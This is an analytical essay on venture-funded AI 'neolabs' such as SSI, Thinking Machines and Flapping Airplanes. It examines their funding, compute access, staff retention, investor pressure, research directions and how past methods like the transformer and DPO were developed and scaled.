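Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Ilya Sutskever's company, has raised the most money and shown the least work, though the amount it has raised is uncertain. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a comparison of six neolabs by the forecasting company FutureSearch, puts the total at $8 billion, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts it at $7 billion. SSI did not disclose the size of Nvidia's investment in July 2026, which Bloomberg put at $5 billion, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026). The Globes article suggested in August that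 a first product might be close.

In the announcement by NVIDIA (2026), Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Nvidia invested after a rare look at that research, so its investment is better evidence of the research's promise than a founder's reputation, though Nvidia will also supply the computers. The announcement fits both sides of Sutskever's argument with Dwarkesh Patel. SSI spent two years developing an idea with modest resources, as Sutskever said a small lab could, and now needs a very large computer to find out how good the idea is.

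Thinking Machines has released Tinker, a tool for adapting existing models, and Inkling, a language model with 975 billion parameters. When Inkling appeared, it ranked thirteenth of about 100 models on an Artificial Analysis index. A company less than two years old can therefore train a respectable large model, but its method is fairly close to the frontier labs' own. Reflection AI, which develops models with public weights, has done something similar. Its first model, Beam 1.0, scored 30 on the index in October, when the fifth-placed model scored 54.

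Flapping Airplanes is a better example of exploratory research. It raised $180 million in January 2026 and $1 billion later in the year, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. Asher Spector, a co-founder, said that getting even 10% more out of each chip could be very valuable. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a gain of that size would save it roughly $4.5 billion. Flapping Airplanes plans to sell its technology to other companies, so it could succeed without building a leading model. But the potential savings also give OpenAI a reason to look for such gains itself.

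Discovery Loop, Jeff Dean's company, says its agents have run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops since August, or about 40 a day, according to EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). In each loop, the agents run experiments, study the results and use them to improve the company's models or computing systems, or to choose what to investigate next. The count is a poor measure of the loops' value, because many loops that each adjust a setting may achieve less than one good idea. Discovery Loop has shown its early results to only a small group of companies.

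None of the four has yet published anything that meets Markus Wulfmeier's standard of a result that forces the leading labs to revise their assumptions. This is unsurprising for Discovery Loop, which is only four months old.

### The compute gap

FutureSearch forecast when each of six neolabs would first have a frontier model. To count as having one, a company that releases its models must have one reach the top five on a recognised index. If a company doesn't release its models, press reports and independent experts must credibly establish that one is good enough. The table gives the median forecasts, with the 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

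| Company | Compute at the end of 2028, in gigawatts | First frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| SSI | 0.29 (0.06 to 1.09) | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.6) | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) |
| Thinking Machines | 0.9 (0.15 to 1.8) | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 0.16 (0.025 to 0.75) | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) |
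| Discovery Loop | 0.21 (0.01 to 1.15) | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) |
| AMI Labs | 0.028 (0.003 to 0.21) | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) |

FutureSearch compares these figures with the 10 gigawatts OpenAI's Stargate project is heading towards. Thinking Machines would have about a tenth of that, and AMI less than a three-hundredth. Nvidia has agreed to supply Thinking Machines with at least a gigawatt from early 2027, so the median forecast of 0.9 gigawatts at the end of 2028 implies that the forecasters expect some delay.

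The article concludes that the neolabs have little chance of competing, but it gives SSI, Reflection and Thinking Machines each at least an even chance of having produced a frontier model by January 2032. The probability that at least one succeeds is about 88% if their chances are independent, and 50% if all three succeed or fail together. FutureSearch is pessimistic mainly because it expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence first, so its conclusion depends heavily on a separate forecast. It helped to produce the timelines behind *AI 2027*, and that work led it to predict superhuman abilities around 2031.

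The article explains what the forecasters were predicting more fully than how they arrived at their numbers. Their ranges are also very wide, and the high end for SSI's compute is 18 times the low end.

A place in the top five is also an odd test of whether small companies can do research that large labs neglect. A neolab could design a better memory for language models, license it to OpenAI and never appear on a leaderboard. FutureSearch makes a similar point about AMI, whose world models wouldn't appear on an index of text models.

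Even AMI should have enough compute for serious experiments. If an Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 28 megawatts would run 20,000 of them. These chips could complete a training run the size of the Allen Institute's Olmo Hybrid in about nine hours, but would need six months to match Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, a model that will be nearly four years old by the end of 2028. AMI could therefore test an architecture at a much larger scale than most academic work, but might still be unable to show that it beats the best models of the day.

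*Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) points out that a neolab with no customers can devote most of its compute to research. But it may struggle to get enough chips, because Nvidia gives priority to companies that buy more. Radical thinks several years of guaranteed compute is now harder to get than money. Reflection pays SpaceX $150 million a month for computing capacity, and either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. The $4.6 billion Reflection has raised would cover about 30 months of this rent if it spent the money on nothing else.

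Chinese companies have done better with limited resources. Kahn and Goldman name DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as young companies whose models compete with those of the leading American labs. Neither needs to hire from the small group of researchers that Thinking Machines and SSI recruit from.

### Keeping the researchers

In January 2026, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left Thinking Machines and returned to OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that they left mainly for money, though some staff had also found the company's product plans unclear. The three men joined OpenAI's product side, run by Fidji Simo, rather than Mark Chen's research group. Their move from a neolab to a job closer to the market was the opposite of the one investors describe.

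A neolab can offer its first employees shares that may one day be worth billions, but a large company can offer shares they can sell much sooner. Suppose a researcher's stake in a neolab has a 5% chance of being worth $1 billion and is otherwise worthless. On average it is worth $50 million, but many people would prefer a guaranteed $30 million from Meta. Meta can easily afford that, so a neolab can lose staff even when its research is going well.

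Axios noted that SSI lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025. Meta also lost several of the researchers it had recruited at great expense, so quick departures are a problem for large labs as well as neolabs. But a departure usually hurts a company of 50 people more than it hurts a large lab, because the smaller company's research may depend on what one person knows.

Flapping Airplanes tries to avoid bidding wars for researchers by hiring people who aren't famous yet. Its 11 employees in January included an 18-year-old high-school student, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. This should keep salaries down until other companies notice who is good. Reflection has recruited more conventionally, growing from about 60 people to 230 in a year. FutureSearch expects Reflection to have 14 former senior staff of the three main frontier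 labs by August 2027, compared with 3 at SSI. Neolabs can therefore recruit, but they also have to keep their research teams together when rivals make offers.

### Selling to a larger company

Larger companies absorb some neolabs. Nvidia hired the team behind Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, one of the eight inventors of the transformer. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* described the hire as part of an expected consolidation of start-ups. Google previously paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, another of the eight, with part of his team from Character.ai.

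Selling a start-up to a large lab can be good for its research. Axios suggested in 2025 that the largest companies might buy promising start-ups because these companies have the infrastructure to develop their former employees' ideas. A neolab would then test an idea that a large lab had turned down, and the large lab would pay for the idea only once it worked. Smaller organisations would benefit, though perhaps less than their founders hoped.

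But a buyer may want only the people and not their project. In the worst case Radical describes, employees leave for ten times the pay and nobody uses what the company invented. Radical also notes that few suitable buyers remain, because most of the large cloud companies already have a partner among the labs. The software company SAP, which bought Prior Labs, is a useful exception because it isn't competing to build the best general model.

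### When investors want revenue

The founders who complained about quarterly releases now depend on investors who will eventually want a return. Leonis calculates what someone investing today would make if two labs each became worth $100 billion. One is a superintelligence lab valued at $32 billion that needs another $15 billion before it has anything to sell. The other is valued at $1 billion and needs $300 million. The investor would make about 2.5 times their money on the superintelligence lab and about 87 times on the smaller one. To produce a tenfold return, the superintelligence lab would have to become worth nearly $400 billion.

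Hardly any research result is worth $400 billion unless it leads to a general model that millions of people pay for. A neolab with a valuation of $32 billion can't satisfy its investors with a modest improvement to attention or a good tool for inspecting neurons. High valuations help a company recruit researchers, but they also push it towards the market its founders left.

Radical cites OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that a new team can reach the frontier. Both started with a strong emphasis on research, and they now compete fiercely to sell coding agents. A neolab that succeeds as they did can expect to face the pressure that Stern described. Thinking Machines may already be on this path, since FutureSearch thinks it could become a great business without a frontier model.

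The pressure may come sooner if a large lab starts selling the same thing. Radical cites Magic and Poolside, two start-ups that built coding models before Codex and Claude Code overtook them. SSI has more protection than most, because $8 billion will support 50 people for a long time if they are careful with their compute. A company that rents chips at $150 million a month can't economise in this way.

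Some investors can wait for returns. Leonis expects governments and very rich individuals to pay for slow, expensive research, and companies such as Nvidia to pay when they benefit in other ways. It thinks ordinary venture capital suits research that can produce revenue within about 24 months, but only 8% of the money has gone to labs doing such research. If Leonis is right, many neolabs have taken money from investors who are less patient than the research requires.

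### Whether neolabs have the same ideas

Radical sorts neolabs into six approaches:

- World models, at AMI and World Labs.
- Systems that improve themselves, at Recursive and Inherent.
- Reinforcement learning, at Ineffable and Reflection.
- Continual learning, at Core Automation and Adaption Labs.
- Diffusion, at Inception Labs.
- Energy-based models, at Logical Intelligence. Such a model scores whole answers against a set of constraints and searches for the best one, instead of writing one token at a time.

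The approaches Radical lists are more varied than the frontier labs' main products, but its categories are loose. It puts Flapping Airplanes under energy-based models, though the company says it aims to use less data and compute. It also groups Reflection with Ineffable under reinforcement learning, which makes the two seem more alike than they are, because Reflection's first product is a language model.

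Several companies have crowded into automating research, including Recursive, Inherent, Discovery Loop, Core Automation and Mirendil. Mirendil's founders left Anthropic in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*. The company raised $200 million in June. OpenAI and Anthropic are pursuing the same goal with far more compute. Each founder may be right that this is the most valuable problem, but in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, researchers can achieve less when they all choose the most valuable problem than when some choose another.

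Investors encourage neolabs to differ from the large labs more than from each other. A founder has to explain why OpenAI won't do the same thing, but a second world-model company is easier to fund once the first has raised a billion dollars. Leonis notes that enthusiasm for one funding round becomes part of the argument for a higher price in the next.

Interpretability isn't among Radical's six approaches, even though Goodfire has raised money for it. Leonis groups safety research with some scientific and probabilistic work that is cheap to test but slow to earn money. Only nine of its 119 companies are in this group, and they received 2% of the money, or about $1.9 billion. So interpretability, the direction on Stern's list that large labs have the strongest economic reason to neglect, also attracts little venture capital. The reason is much the same in both cases, as the benefits go mostly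 to people who don't pay for the work.

Small companies look better placed to build models specialised for one field. The venture firm NEA's *the ai neolab wild west* cites Carnegie Mellon University research in which a model trained on specialised data before reinforcement learning did better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. The advantage grew on harder tasks. A company with unusual data on proteins or German law could therefore have something that a larger lab's compute doesn't replace.

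Smaller organisations also have some room to work on agents. NeoCognition (2026) announced $40 million in funding for agents that learn on the job and become experts in one kind of work. Its founders ran a group at Ohio State University that, by the company's account, was developing agents based on language models well before ChatGPT. Universities can evidently work on a subject before it becomes popular, though the researchers may then leave for a start-up.

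### Where earlier advances began

Past advances are a better guide to what small organisations can do than companies that started last year are. The table follows four of these advances from their first tests to their use in much larger models.

| Advance | Where it began | Largest model in the early work | Who scaled it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | Google | About 0.2 billion parameters | OpenAI, to 175 billion in GPT-3 |
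| State-space models, 2021 to 2023 | Stanford, then Carnegie Mellon and Princeton | 2.8 billion (Mamba) | AI21 Labs and Nvidia, in hybrids with attention |
| Direct preference optimisation, 2023 | Stanford | 6 billion | Meta, to 405 billion in Llama 3.1 |
| Group relative policy optimisation, 2024 | DeepSeek | 7 billion | DeepSeek, to 671 billion in R1 |

In the most important case, the transformer, a smaller organisation made the most of a large company's idea. Google built the transformer on attention, which researchers at the University of Montreal and elsewhere had introduced for translation in 2014. OpenAI, then small, saw what the transformer could do at scale sooner than Google did. According to Radical, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised only $5.3 billion before ChatGPT came out, less than a seventh of what the neolabs have raised since 2024.

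State-space models followed the usual path from universities to companies. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, used Mamba layers in a hybrid model with 398 billion parameters, more than 100 times the size of the largest model in the Mamba paper.

Direct preference optimisation teaches a model to give answers that people prefer. Labs used to train a separate model to predict people's preferences, then use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted score. Rafael Rafailov and his colleagues at Stanford found a way to train directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely than in the starting model. Their method is simpler and needs less compute, the kind of improvement that a university group with few chips has a reason to look for.

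DeepSeek's method came from a similar shortage. In ordinary reinforcement learning for language models, a second large model estimates how well the first is likely to score. DeepSeek instead has the model answer each question several times and rewards the answers that score above the group's average. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 25%, so training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. Removing the second model saves a lot of memory.

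These cases suggest that an organisation can invent an important method using a model of a few billion parameters or fewer, which most neolabs and some universities can afford to train. Showing that the method works at the frontier has usually taken more money. DeepSeek did both with funding from the hedge fund High-Flyer.

Four famous successes can't show how often a small group's idea survives at scale, because the failures are forgotten. The four still offer little support to the neolabs' investors, since none of the methods began at a venture-funded start-up. Two came from universities, one from Google and one from a company with a wealthy parent. The neolab boom is too recent for a fair comparison, but researchers were clearly exploring new ideas before venture capital began funding that work.

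### Universities and public funders

Neolabs get some of their researchers from universities, so exploratory research can shrink at universities as it grows at neolabs. Ben Spector took leave from his doctorate at Stanford to start Flapping Airplanes. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford professor who helped invent direct preference optimisation, founded Inception Labs. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had not seen so much turnover in a decade of teaching, and that it might become harder to train the next generation.

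Large companies take even more researchers. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (Schneier on Security), cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. The model compares top-cited researchers about five years into their careers with ten-year veterans who have an average citation record, and it gives the younger group 100 times the veterans' chance of leaving for industry in the next year. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. If a doctoral student costs a university $100,000 a year, the same money would support 625 students for four years.

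Universities can't compete on pay, but they can offer researchers the freedom to publish. Schneier and Sanders mention studies in which companies that let researchers publish could hire them for about 20% less. Universities' advantage has probably grown, because Google DeepMind has made publishing harder and many neolabs publish little.

Public institutions can also build things that nobody expects to profit from. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, worked with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre on Apertus, a language model with public weights, code and training data. Its developers respected restrictions on data use and included local European languages, but didn't intend it to compete with the frontier labs. Researchers can study how its training data affected its behaviour, which they can't do with a commercial model whose data is secret. That makes it useful for interpretability,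 though what they learn may not hold for much more capable models.

A public funder could do something similar for new architectures by paying for the missing tests at an intermediate size. A hundred training runs the size of Olmo Hybrid would cost at most about $53 million, less than a third of the first funding round at Flapping Airplanes. A large research agency could afford that. It could also require teams to publish their failures. MiniMax's account of why it went back to full attention was useful to its competitors because it described a failure, but companies don't often publish such information.

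Public money doesn't always come on these terms. FutureSearch lists the UK's Sovereign AI fund among the investors in Ineffable Intelligence, along with Sequoia, Nvidia and Google. The fund's shares may make money for taxpayers, but an investor has less reason than a grant-giver to insist that the company publish what it learns.

Universities won't choose neglected subjects just because they don't need to make a profit. Academics need citations and grants, and their students need jobs, so they also have reasons to work on language models. In the study by Klinger and colleagues, some leading American universities were among the organisations with the least varied research. A funder that wants alternatives will probably have to ask for them specifically and accept that most will fail.
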